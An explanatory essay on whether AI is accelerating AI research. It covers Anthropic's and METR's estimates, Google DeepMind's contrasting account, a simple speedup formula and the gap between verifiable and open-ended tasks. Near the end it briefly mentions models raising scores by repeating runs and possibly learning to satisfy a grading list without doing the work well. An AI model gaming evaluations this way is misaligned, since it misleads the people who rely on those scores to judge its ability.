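Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

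METR has examined how AI has affected Anthropic's progress, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

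Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. FutureSearch notes that, according to the model's official description, Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. But a month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

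The companies disagree less about who writes the code than about how much it speeds up research. If AI did a fraction f of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. With f at 26 per cent, that is only 1.35 times. Doubling the speed would require AI to take over half the work, or to make people much faster at the rest. A company can therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still see little acceleration, if its researchers spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results.

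METR's figure is the best evidence so far that the effect at one company is large. But Anthropic was also buying far more computing power in the same period, so the two causes are hard to separate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews the published research and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at improving themselves. The research doesn't yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

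### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

How easily success can be verified helps explain why the same generation of models can prove famous theorems and fail at ordinary research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but that success in much of AI research is not easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

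There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning can reward a proof that a checker accepts, but nobody can write a program that recognises an important question or a well-judged plan. Test scores also exaggerate general ability, because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI judged models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, the best two scored 65 per cent on average.

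The gap may not be permanent. Hong and colleagues turned open-ended work into a list of points that a marker can score, and a company could train a model on such lists. The model might then learn to satisfy the list without doing the work well, much as Sol and Fable got better scores by repeating their runs. It is not yet known whether training on experts' judgements will close the gap, but closing it matters more to brain-level performance than another perfect score in mathematics.

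Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they argue that its effects on society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. This claim is about AI's use and doesn't imply a ceiling on its ability. For example, a hospital could take ten years to adopt a system that already works. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who contributed to AAAI's report, told Live Science that big technological advances have usually needed 10 to 20 years to produce big returns. Slow adoption could also hold back the technology by delaying the revenue that pays for larger training runs.
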